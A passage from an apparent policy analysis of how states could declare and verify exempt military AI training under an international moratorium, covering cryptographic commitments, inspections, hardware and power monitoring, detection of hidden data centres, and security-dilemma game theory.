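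This account comes from an organisation investigating its own critics, and both men refused to take part. Their supporters regard them as whistleblowers. Whoever was right about Douma, the secrecy rules did not stop people who believed the organisation had reached the wrong conclusion.

An inspector who thought State A's model might escape its makers' control would have an even stronger motive to leak. The MIRI draft encourages whistleblowers in other provisions, so it would need a rule on what such an inspector may do with a classified file. The best rule would probably let the inspector take the warning to somebody else with clearance, since an inspector without that option may go to a newspaper.

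The OPCW's penalties would not deter everyone. It can discipline its staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. On former staff, the OPCW itself can impose a written censure, a ban on future employment and the loss of benefits such as provident fund payments. The convention also exempts the organisation from liability. These penalties would not undo the damage if an inspector leaked a list of unrepaired weaknesses in State A's power grid.

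The UN's weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s failed more seriously, because a government used them for spying. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had the job of finding and removing Iraq's banned weapons. At its request, the United States installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages from the Iraqi security services, which were hiding the weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States reportedly gave UNSCOM the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Press reports said the material helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

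If the Washington Post's account is right, a second operation had nothing to do with disarmament. The Post reported that American technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's video equipment in 1996, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to listen to the Iraqi military. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but refused to comment on whether UNSCOM had known. A UN panel later recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, as Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

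Under the MIRI draft, the inspectors at the training site represent Washington and Beijing. That is reasonable for an agreement between rivals who each want to check for themselves. But each government should assume that anything the other's inspectors see will reach the other's intelligence services, and should design its declaration accordingly.

### Who should receive the declaration?

State A could report to the technical body, to State B alone, or to a small panel of people with security clearance. The technical body can compare reports from every member and count each state's exempt training the same way. However, the United States and China appoint its director through the Executive Council, so smaller states might doubt its independence. The two rivals might doubt its security because it employs many people.

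Reporting to State B alone would follow the precedent of START I. State B can check the report against intelligence from its satellites and spies, and it has the strongest motive to look for mistakes. But it is also the country from which State A most wants to hide the details. Other members would learn nothing, though a dangerous model could harm them too.

A panel of perhaps five named people could see more than either. Before the early exhibitions of weapons under START I, the visiting side proposed up to 25 inspectors, and the host could object to individuals. Rivals in a moratorium could likewise propose names and reject each other's. The panel's small size would make a leak easier to trace, but a foreign intelligence service would have only five people to bribe or threaten. State B would also have to accept the panel's word on documents that State B could not read.

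No recipient should receive the whole declaration, so State A should divide it into layers. State B and the technical body would receive the figures that determine how dangerous the run could be, such as its size. The technical body would also receive a general description of the data and methods. The most sensitive records would stay at the site, where the panel could read them if State B raised a specific concern.

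This division is workable because the size of a run matters a lot for safety but reveals little about State A's networks. The training data is harder to handle because it is the agency's most sensitive secret and also among the best evidence of whether the model is really for cyber-defence or for general use.

### When should State A report?

Only a report before the run gives anyone a chance to object. Arms control treaties have often allowed reports after the event. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Notification Protocol* for START I, for example, each side reported changes in its forces within five days after they happened. If State A trained its model on 10,000 chips and reported five days after starting, less than a day of the run would remain. On the 320 chips that the model clause allows, nearly six months would remain. The chip limit therefore gives even a late report some value.

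Reports during the run would show whether State A was keeping to its plan. A monthly figure for the computation used so far would be enough for State B to see whether the run was on course to exceed its limit. After the run, a final report would give the total computation used and the results of safety tests.

State A might accept early notice more readily if it could give a run's size and dates beforehand and withhold the details. But it could then alter the details before anyone saw them. If the panel asked in September what data the agency had used in March, State A could produce a list it had written in August.

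### Sealing records with a fingerprint

A cryptographic commitment prevents this kind of rewriting. State A keeps the document and gives its rival only a short digital fingerprint of it, which doesn't reveal the contents. If State A later shows the document to the panel, the panel can recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches.

A hash function produces the fingerprint by turning a file of any length into a string of fixed length, such as 256 ones and zeros. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files with the same string. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts. State A's 10,000 chips would need roughly a trillion years, even if each attempt took only one arithmetic operation.

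A short document needs extra protection, because State B could guess its contents. If the record contained only "electricity networks" or "water networks", State B could calculate the fingerprint of each phrase and see which one matched. State A therefore adds a long random number to the record before sealing it and keeps the number secret. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes also including a random number supplied by the inspectors, which proves that the state sealed the record after receiving that number.

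State A would also want to be able to reveal one record without revealing the others. Philippe and colleagues use a Merkle tree to do this. The state makes a fingerprint of each record, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left, which it hands over. With eight records, State A could later prove that its list of training data was among them by showing the list and three other fingerprints. The panel would learn nothing about the other seven records.

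Philippe and colleagues designed their system for North Korea, which might fear that the United States would use a full list of its nuclear sites to choose targets. The system divides the country into a grid of 151,200 points, each with a sealed entry that either describes a site or records that there is none. If the United States suspected a site at a particular point, it could ask North Korea to open that point's entry. An entry describing the site would show that North Korea had declared it from the start; otherwise, inspectors would need to visit.

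For a training run, each sealed entry could cover a day instead of a point on the map. State A could seal a daily log entry of what its exempt chips had done and send the entry's fingerprint to the technical body that evening. If State B's satellites detected unusual heat from a second building nearby on 12 May, the panel could ask to read that day's entry.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a way to link such entries. Each warhead has a "passport" in which every new record is tied to the previous one, so a state cannot change an old record without affecting the later ones. If State A linked its daily entries this way, it could not rewrite May's log in August undetected, because the technical body would already hold the fingerprints for June and July.

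Rivals may not trust each other's hash functions. Perry's system therefore combines American and Russian functions, and remains secure as long as one of them does. An agreement with China could include a Chinese function in the same way. Philippe and colleagues add that researchers had for years expected SHA-1, an older function, to fail before anyone produced two files with the same fingerprint. States would therefore probably have time to reseal their records if a function began to look weak.

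The mathematics is well tested but has little track record in arms control. The passport system's developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023, but getting two hostile governments to rely on it would be much harder.

### A declaration for State A's run

Suppose that the model clause is in force with an allowance of 10^25 FLOP, and that State A has already used 2×10^24 on experiments. On 30 January it declares a run that will start on 1 March. The declaration could look like this:

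| Item | Technical body sees | State B sees | Stays sealed at the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Military exception | Military exception | Nothing |
| Site | Full address and building plan | Location to the nearest minute | Internal network diagram |
| Chips | 320 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers | 320 H100-equivalents | Daily log of their use |
| Dates | 1 March to 31 August | Starts in March, lasts about six months | Detailed schedule |
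| Size of the run | 5×10^24 FLOP | 5×10^24 FLOP | Calculation behind the estimate |
| Allowance left afterwards | 3×10^24 FLOP | 3×10^24 FLOP | Records of the experiments |
| Starting point | New model, not further training of an old one | The same | Initial parameters |
| Purpose | Repairing weaknesses in electricity and water networks | Defence of networks on State A's territory | Names of the networks |
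| Training data | Types of data and the amount of each | Nothing | Full list and the data itself |
| Methods | Names of the techniques | Confirmation that all are on the approved list | Training code |
| Contractors | Company names | Number of companies | Staff list |
| Safety tests, due 30 September | Summary of the results | Whether the model passed | Full results and finished model |
| Fingerprint | 256-bit string | The same string | Random numbers used for sealing |

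The fingerprint filed in January covers only the records that exist by then, such as the code and the list of data. State A would add the daily log entries during the run, and the test results and finished model afterwards.

The location may be the hardest entry for State A to accept. A site with 320 chips is much easier to hide than one with 10,000, so State A would be disclosing a site that State B might not know about. Giving the location to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude is a compromise. It tells State B where to point its satellites without identifying the building, though in open countryside the rounding may do little to conceal it.

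State B would object that it learns nothing about the data, and that "passed" means little without the test results. It might settle for the panel's right to read the data and the results at the site. The run's starting point would matter to State B because it would show whether State A was training one model in stages.

### False and incomplete declarations

A declaration records what State A claims, and its fingerprint lets the panel confirm that State A has not changed the claim since. Neither proves that the claim is true, because State A could seal a false list of data as easily as an accurate one, and the panel would later find that the false list matched its fingerprint.

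Perry argues that nuclear states have good reasons to keep accurate records of their warheads. A mistake could leave a weapon unaccounted for and open to theft, and keeping a second, false database would add to that risk. This argument is weaker for training runs. An agency needs accurate logs to fix problems with its own training, but it could keep those and give the panel a false set without losing track of anything dangerous.

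A declaration can also be accurate about the runs it lists but omit another. If State A trained a second model on 1,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse, every entry in the table could still be correct. The North Korean grid would help only if State B already suspected the warehouse and knew where it was.

A detailed false declaration is risky for State A because a defector could bring State B a genuine training log. State B could then compare it with the log State A had sealed, and State A could not claim a misunderstanding. But State B can't count on defectors. To check whether State A's entries are true during the run, it would need evidence that State A did not write, such as measurements taken from the chips.

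## Convincing a rival without revealing the secret

To believe State A's declaration, State B needs evidence the agency could not have made up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the checking of an AI agreement into smaller questions, three of which matter here: whether the agency trained the model as it declared, whether its 320 declared chips did anything else, and whether State A has other chips that it never declared.

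These questions need different evidence, since even a perfect check of the declared run would not detect a second cluster in another city. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually answer all three with confidence. For now, they expect a determined state could get around most of the technical checks, and they describe whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work as the methods closest to ready.

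### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. A country that promises to dismantle a warhead has to convince others that a sealed container holds a real one, but measurements good enough to prove it would also reveal the design. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to let the IAEA monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. Its engineers developed an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or no. Detectors recorded the radiation from a closed container, and a computer in a shielded case compared the readings with agreed limits. A green light meant that the container held more than an agreed minimum of weapon-grade plutonium. The initiative ended in 2002, before either country had placed any material under the new inspections.

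An information barrier works only if both sides trust the same device. The host fears that it will store or transmit the secret readings, and the inspector fears that it will show green whatever is in the container. Each side therefore has reason to distrust a device built by the other. In a joint project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway tried to reduce this problem by designing a simple barrier together. The inspector cannot take a device home for examination after it has measured a warhead, because it might still hold the readings. But if the host receives several identical copies, the inspector can choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

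In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a protocol in which no computer handles the secret. An inspector fires neutrons through the object and counts how many reach each detector behind it. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one detector. The host first secretly loads that detector with 700 counts, so a genuine warhead brings the total to about 1,000. A fake that lets 500 through would bring it to about 1,200. Every detector should reach the same total if the warhead is genuine, so the inspector learns nothing about its design. The inspector also decides at random which loaded detectors to use on the object and which to use on a warhead already accepted as genuine, so the host has to load them all honestly. Researchers at Princeton demonstrated a version in 2016 with blocks of metal instead of warheads.

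The protocol needs a genuine warhead for comparison, and a training run has no equivalent because nobody else has trained the same model. But two of its ideas transfer well to AI. The inspector can be given only a yes-or-no answer, and can choose what to check after the host has committed to its records.

### Repeating parts of the run

Training consists of many small steps, in each of which the chips process some data and slightly adjust the model's parameters. If someone repeats a step with the same starting parameters, data and code, the result should be nearly identical. Inspectors could use this to check State A's run without seeing its contents:

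1. The agency divides the run into short segments. For each one it saves the parameters at the start and end, along with the data and code, and sends the technical body a fingerprint of these records.
2. The inspectors then choose some segments at random.
3. The agency takes the records of those segments to a computer that both states trust, which checks them against the fingerprints.
4. The computer repeats the training in each segment and compares the result with the saved end point.
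5. The inspectors learn only whether the two match.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a commercial version of this method, for customers who want to check that a company fine-tuned a model as promised.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the run. If a fraction f of the segments is false, the probability that n random checks all miss the false ones is (1 − f)^n, so the probability of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding one.

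The table applies this to State A's run of 5×10^24 FLOP. It assumes that the agency divides the run into 100,000 segments, each less than three minutes long, and that the trusted computer has 32 chips, a tenth as many as the exempt site.

| Share of segments that is false | Computation in those segments | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Time on the trusted computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
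| 10% | 5×10^23 FLOP | 29 | 13 hours |
| 1% | 5×10^22 FLOP | 300 | 5 days |
| 0.2% | 10^22 FLOP | 1,500 | 27 days |
| 0.1% | 5×10^21 FLOP | 3,000 | 54 days |

The third row is a sensible target, because the MIRI draft lets anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without a report. The 1,500 checks would repeat 1.5% of the run. The agency would have to save a lot of data, since one copy of a large model in training can take more than a terabyte. Inspectors could reduce the storage needed by choosing about eight segments each evening, so that the agency could then delete the other copies from that day.

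A match shows that the sealed data and code turn one saved version of the model into the next. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors would also need tests of the data and code, and that researchers have yet to develop some of those tests.

Small differences in arithmetic also make checking harder. A chip rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, note that the same computation can give different results on different hardware, or even on the same hardware with a different schedule. Inspectors therefore have to accept near matches, which makes the check less precise. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, largely removed this uncertainty for finished models. He wrote software for ordinary processors that predicted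 every bit of a language model's calculations on several types of NVIDIA chip, including the H100. His experiments did not cover training, and *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in training systems optimised for speed.

The trusted computer raises the same problem as the information barrier. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of it. State B would supply the chips and guard them against tampering, while State A would control the building and everything that leaves it. This arrangement is meant to let only the yes-or-no answers out. If it failed, State A's network maps would be on a machine that its rival had built. Scher and Thiergart call such a shared facility "a tall order" and think its development would have to start years before anyone needed it.

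### Zero-knowledge proofs

State A could avoid the shared computer if it could prove its claims mathematically. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. To prove a calculation correct, State A would turn it into a large set of equations, seal the values in them, and answer random mathematical challenges about those values. If any part of the calculation were wrong, the proof would almost certainly fail. State B could check the proof on its own computer, usually within seconds, and would learn little beyond the general form of the calculation.

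These proofs take a very long time to compute. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single step of light fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on one data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, State A's 320 chips would need about 500 years to prove a six-month run. The ratio would probably be higher for full training, because light fine-tuning leaves most of the model unchanged.

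Random sampling could reduce this work too. Proving only 300 of the 100,000 segments would take about three times as much computation as the original run. State A's 10,000 chips could do that in under three weeks if the ratio held for full training. Nobody has shown that it does, and a proof also needs far more memory than the training step it covers.

Proving a claim about the finished model takes less computation than proving how it was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a step-by-step proof of training as impractical for large language models, and instead proves how well a model performs on a test. The developer first seals the parameters. The inspector then chooses the questions, and the developer proves what the sealed model scored on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less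 than half a second. State A would have to disclose the model's general design, but not its parameters or training data. State B would learn what the model could do, but very little about how State A had trained it.

### Security features in the chips

AI chips can also help verify their own use. Some chips already will not start unless their basic software carries an approved signature. Some can also run an agreed program on encrypted data that neither the owner nor the inspector can read. Baker and colleagues propose that such chips sign a certificate for everything they do, recording which code and data produced which model. A complete set of certificates would show that the declared run was genuine and that the chips had done nothing else.

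State B would learn more from this method than from any other, but current chips are not secure enough for it. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 weaknesses in 2024 in the comparable security features of Intel and AMD processors. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after the chip is made. The United States and China would also each have to trust a feature that the other's companies might have designed or built.

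A military exception makes one part of this problem easier, because few chips would need replacing. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion. At the same $30,000 per chip, replacing the 320 chips at State A's exempt site would cost less than $10 million. Once somebody had designed the secure chips, State A could therefore use them there long before the rest of the world had them. Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that engineers could instead fit a separate secure processor next to each existing chip, and thought that one version might take less than two years to design and test.

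The secure hardware does not have to handle the whole run. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a system for protecting personal data in which ordinary chips do most of the computation, while a secure processor recalculates a few randomly chosen steps and stops the training if the results differ by too much. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for the shared computer, but the records stay in the building.

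### Measuring power and network traffic

Inspectors can check whether the declared chips did anything else by measuring their power use from outside. During a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. A model that answers users' questions draws power less regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre with a single power meter at its supply. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations, or about three a day at each site. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs with the most effective disguise they tried, with a false alarm on about one day in 1,000. In small experiments, that disguise also increased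 the computation needed for the same result by 93–267%.

Measurements on real chips support the idea, though only on a small scale. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of the current in a chip's power cables, and identified training with 97% accuracy. Detection fell as low as 48% against one type of disguise, but a second test raised it to at least 98%. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, needed no examples of forbidden work. He recorded the current of one chip while it was idle or running a model, then looked for anything that differed from those recordings. The method caught all 188 periods of hidden training in a day-long test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It depends on the initial recordings being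 complete and honest, so inspectors would have to supervise them closely. Kimpson used a very small model, and nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier training cluster.

These methods can distinguish training from other work, so they are less useful at State A's exempt site, where training is expected, than at most data centres. They would be most useful for the 9,680 chips that remain under normal inspection, and at the exempt site after the declared run has ended.

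During the run, State B would have to rely on compute accounting to show that the chips had no time for other work. The declared run should keep all 320 chips busy for the full six months. Repeating segments on the same type of chip helps check this by showing how long the work actually takes. If a segment needed only half the declared time, State A would have to explain what the chips did in the other half.

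Baker and colleagues expect such estimates to be imprecise, but the site's small size also limits the effect of errors. A 10% error in estimating a year's work by 320 chips would leave about 10^24 FLOP unexplained, roughly the strict threshold. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same percentage error would leave 3×10^25 FLOP unexplained.

Power readings also reveal a little about the secret. The way power use rises and falls during training depends partly on the model's size and how the chips share the work, so State A would want the meter to show inspectors only an alarm.

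Another option is to put a network tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The taps would send inspectors a fingerprint of everything that passes through, while the owner would keep the data itself. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and have the matching data checked in a secure facility. With 3,200 checks, they would have a 96% chance of noticing if 0.1% of the records were false.

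The design deals unusually well with the problem of trusting one device. A passive splitter, a piece of glass fibre with no processor, divides the light in the cable so that each side receives its own copy. State A can see that only fingerprints reach State B, and State B can check that the fingerprints are genuine. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They have not built one yet, and their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. The taps would also check only what leaves the site, and an agency that wanted to use a model inside the building would have little need to send it anywhere.

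### Searching for undeclared chips

For undeclared chips, State B would rely first on national technical means (its own satellites, signals interception and other intelligence). Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed such monitoring and forbade the parties to interfere with it. A moratorium could include the same rule.

Whether satellites can find a data centre depends mostly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that they can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts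 and missed all four below it.

State B would therefore probably have found State A's original 10,000-chip site, but it would probably not find a secret one with 320 or even 1,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if a state actively concealed its data centres, State B could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But their figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

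Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities have found smaller loads. Sacramento's utility flagged customers averaging more than 3.8 kilowatts, and British Columbia's reduced electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that finding the less obvious sites in the United States would in many cases take about as many visits as the country's workplace safety inspectors make, around 30,000 a year.

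State A's utilities would have to provide the records. The method is therefore valuable to a government that wants to catch private companies on its own territory, but a rival could not rely on records that the suspected government controls.

Supply-chain records are harder for one government to control. A few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines and memory they require, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. The main chips this would miss are those sold before the moratorium. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would be a thousandth of that million.

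People may be the best source of information about sites this small. Scher suggests whistleblower rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview engineers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at inspected sites.

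If each person in a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the sampling formula suggests that a project with 500 people would almost certainly be reported that year, while one with 50 would have roughly a 40% chance. This assumes that people decide independently. Intelligence agencies also choose staff partly for their ability to keep secrets, so each person may be less likely to report. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of these methods unclear, although they are the easiest to start using.

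### Inspecting a secret site

A tip about a warehouse is of limited use unless someone can inspect it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The OPCW must give the host at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. Its Executive Council can stop the visit only if three quarters of the Council's members vote to do so within 12 hours of the request. The MIRI draft, by contrast, requires consensus before a visit.

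The host may protect its secrets through managed access. It can remove papers, cover equipment, switch off screens and ask inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. At State A's warehouse, inspectors might count the chips and trace the power cables while cloths covered the labels and screens. State A could refuse to show what the chips were computing, but it would have to offer an alternative, such as repeating part of the work on the shared computer.

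The timetable for chemical weapons inspections would be too slow for AI. A host can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. With the 12 hours' notice before they arrive, the host has up to five days, enough time for 10,000 chips to complete most of State A's training run.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, as Scher notes, even though governments have repeatedly accused each other of breaking the convention. The right to request one may still deter some violations, but nobody knows how effective managed access would be in a real dispute over a military site.

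The convention doesn't let a member refuse a challenge inspection, but the law that the United States passed in 1998 to carry it out lets the president deny any inspection that may threaten national security. Using this power would probably break the treaty, although it would be legal in American courts. Congress would probably want the same power in a moratorium, and China could easily pass a similar law. State B should therefore expect challenge inspections to work best at sites where State A has little to hide.

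### What State B could believe

If State A cooperated fully, State B could believe some parts of the declaration today, mostly because inspectors can be physically present. The table shows how well evidence from the methods available in late 2026 would support the declaration.

| State A's claim | Credible now? | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exempt site has 320 chips | Yes | Inspectors count them and watch the exits |
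| They performed at most 2×10^25 FLOP this year | Yes | The number of chips and their top speed |
| The run used the sealed data and code | Not yet | Repeated segments, once both sides trust a computer |
| The chips did nothing else | Only roughly | Power readings and continuous inspection |
| There is no other site with 10,000 chips | Probably, unless State A has hidden it well | Satellites and chip sales records |
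| There is no other site with 1,000 chips | No | Whistleblowers, if there are any |
| The model is for cyber-defence | No | None that would settle it |

The third claim could become credible within a few years if the two states paid for the shared computer. The claim about small sites will probably stay weak for longer, at least until inspectors can account for the chips sold before the moratorium.

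Better instruments would do little to verify the claim about a training run's purpose, because no measurable property of the run corresponds to what its owner intends. Even if the shared computer confirmed every file, the data might not show the purpose, since for most of the run it could look much like the data for a general-purpose assistant.

Tests of the finished model would help more. For example, State B could write questions about biological weapons, and State A could run them on the shared computer, which would report only a pass or fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has taken part in a pilot of confidential testing with Anthropic, using security features in existing chips. A high score would prove that the model had a dangerous ability, but a low score is weaker evidence because it shows only how the model answered those questions. A good result on the ability that State A openly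 declares would alarm State B, because a model that finds weaknesses in State A's networks could find them in State B's too.

State A could make its claim more useful by replacing it with narrower ones that inspectors could eventually check. It could declare what share of the data was computer code, which abilities the model lacks, and that the model will run only on declared chips with taps on their cables. None of these would show what State A plans to do with the model, so State B would still have to prepare for State A using it to attack.

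## How rivals respond when one state invokes the exception

When State A invokes the exception, State B has to respond without being able to confirm what State A's model is for. It could accept the declared training run, train a similar model, attack the training site or leave the moratorium. Its choice depends largely on what it expects State A to do next.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described how fear alone can start a contest for power. States that fear attack arm themselves, which makes their neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained when this problem is severe and when it is mild. The dilemma is that many steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain's navy, for example, kept its shipping lanes open, but it could also raid any coast and cut off any country's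 trade.

Governments make the problem worse when they overlook it. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo recommended building a line after comparing what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but it left out the possibility that neither would.

The severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to protect your own. If so, states have reason to arm quickly and strike first. The other is whether states can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. A fortress cannot invade anybody, so a state that builds only fortresses alarms its neighbours less than one that builds tanks. Together the two conditions give four situations:

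| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States cannot tell offence from defence | Arms races and reasons to strike first | Some mutual alarm, but both sides can be fairly secure |
| States can tell them apart | Attack is tempting, but preparations give warning | Little danger |

Rivals' beliefs about whether offence has the advantage matter as much as the facts. Before 1914, European governments thought it did and prepared to attack quickly. They learned that trenches and machine guns favoured the defence only after the war had begun.

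State A's cyber-defence model does badly on the second condition because it would be useful for attack as well as repair, and secrecy hides most of the evidence that might reassure State B. An agency can also give a model a new task within minutes, whereas a fortress stays where it is.

The first condition is harder to judge. A model that helps State A repair its networks faster than an attacker can find new weaknesses would favour defence. But engineers need time to test repairs before they install them in a power station, and an attacker may need only one unrepaired weakness. Offence therefore probably has the advantage in the first months after training, even if defence gains it later.

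State B could feel threatened even if it knew that State A would never attack with the model. It may have hidden access to State A's networks, which it keeps as a deterrent. Once State A starts using the model to close off that access, State B has to either exploit it while it still can or lose the deterrent.

### When one invocation changes State B's mind

Jervis compares the dilemma to a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay in place. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, but a hunter who expects another to chase a rabbit will chase one too.

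Suppose that both states would most like to see joint restraint. Here, "refrain" means doing no forbidden training beyond a run that the exception allows, and "train" means going further. State B values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | State A refrains | State A trains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State B refrains | 4 | 0 |
| State B trains | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability State B assigns to State A refraining from training. If State B refrains, its expected payoff is 4p. If it trains, its expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. State B therefore refrains only if 4p is greater than p + 2, or p is above two-thirds.

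Before State A invokes the exception, State B puts the probability p that State A will comply with the moratorium at 0.8. Refraining from training then has an expected value of 3.2 for State B, and training 2.8, so it refrains. The invocation lowers p to 0.6. Refraining now has an expected value of 2.4 and training 2.6, so State B trains, although it still prefers joint restraint and State A may never have planned any training beyond the declared run.

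State B could reasonably lower its estimate that State A is sincere from 0.8 to 0.6 when State A invokes the exception. Suppose State B thinks that the probability of State A invoking the exception in a given year is 30% if State A means to keep to the moratorium and 80% if it is looking for cover. By Bayes' rule, the probability that State A is sincere falls to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8), which is 0.6. If sincere states invoked the exception with a probability of 60%, the result would be 0.75, and State B would still refrain. An invocation is therefore less alarming when sincere states use the exception routinely, though routine use also means more exempt training.

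The result also depends on how badly State B would suffer if it were the only one to refrain. If that outcome were worth 1 instead of 0, State B would refrain whenever p was above one-half, and the invocation would not change its decision. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest cause of the dilemma. A cap on exempt training reduces that fear because it limits how far ahead State A can get with one lawful run.

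Some governments may not have these preferences. If State B would gain most by training while State A refrained, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round State B would train whatever it expected State A to do. If State B instead expected two competing projects to end in catastrophe, it might hold back even if it were sure that State A would train. State A could exploit this by invoking the exception, expecting State B to be too frightened to respond.

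### How a cascade stops

With more than two states, each response can provoke another. Suppose that five states have joined the moratorium and that State A starts training beyond it. Each of the others joins in once a certain number of states are training:

| State | States training before it joins, case 1 | Result | States training before it joins, case 2 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
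| B | 1 | Trains | 1 | Trains |
| C | 2 | Trains | 3 | Refrains |
| D | 3 | Trains | 3 | Refrains |
| E | 4 | Trains | 4 | Refrains |

In the first case, State B responds to State A, State C responds to both, and the moratorium collapses. State E ends up training, although it would have tolerated three other states doing so. In the second case, State C is slightly more tolerant, and the cascade stops after State B.

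Negotiators who want to prevent a collapse should therefore find the state whose response would lead another state to respond. A security guarantee for State C would save the moratorium in the first case, while the same guarantee for State E would leave four states training. In practice, training by the United States or China would alarm other governments far more than training by a small country, so a cascade that either of them started would be harder to stop.

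### When training is faster than diplomacy

State A's original 10,000-chip site could finish the run in six days, well within the 30-day notice period that the model clause requires. If the agency started training on the day it gave notice, State B would probably still be arranging a meeting when the model was finished. Scher and colleagues would require a state to admit inspectors within 24 hours after the Executive Council orders a challenge inspection. Inspectors could then arrive in time to interrupt a six-day run, but State A could block the order if it had a seat on the Council.

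According to Jervis, a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of guessing. The limit of 320 chips in the model clause gives State B this option. It would learn of the run a month before training started and would then have another six months to respond. If State A had 10,000 chips, State B would have to base its decision on what State A could do.

Speed also helps State B somewhat. If it has 10,000 chips of its own, it can catch up within a week of discovering a breach, so it has less reason to train first. But this works only if State B discovers the breach and a week's lead is too short for State A to do serious damage. It also requires both states to keep large numbers of chips ready for training, which makes a breakout easier for either.

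### Germ weapons under the 1972 convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but allows work for protective purposes, so it is a good test of what happens when rivals disagree about what counts as defence. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) noted that the treaty neither defines defensive research nor provides a way to catch cheats.

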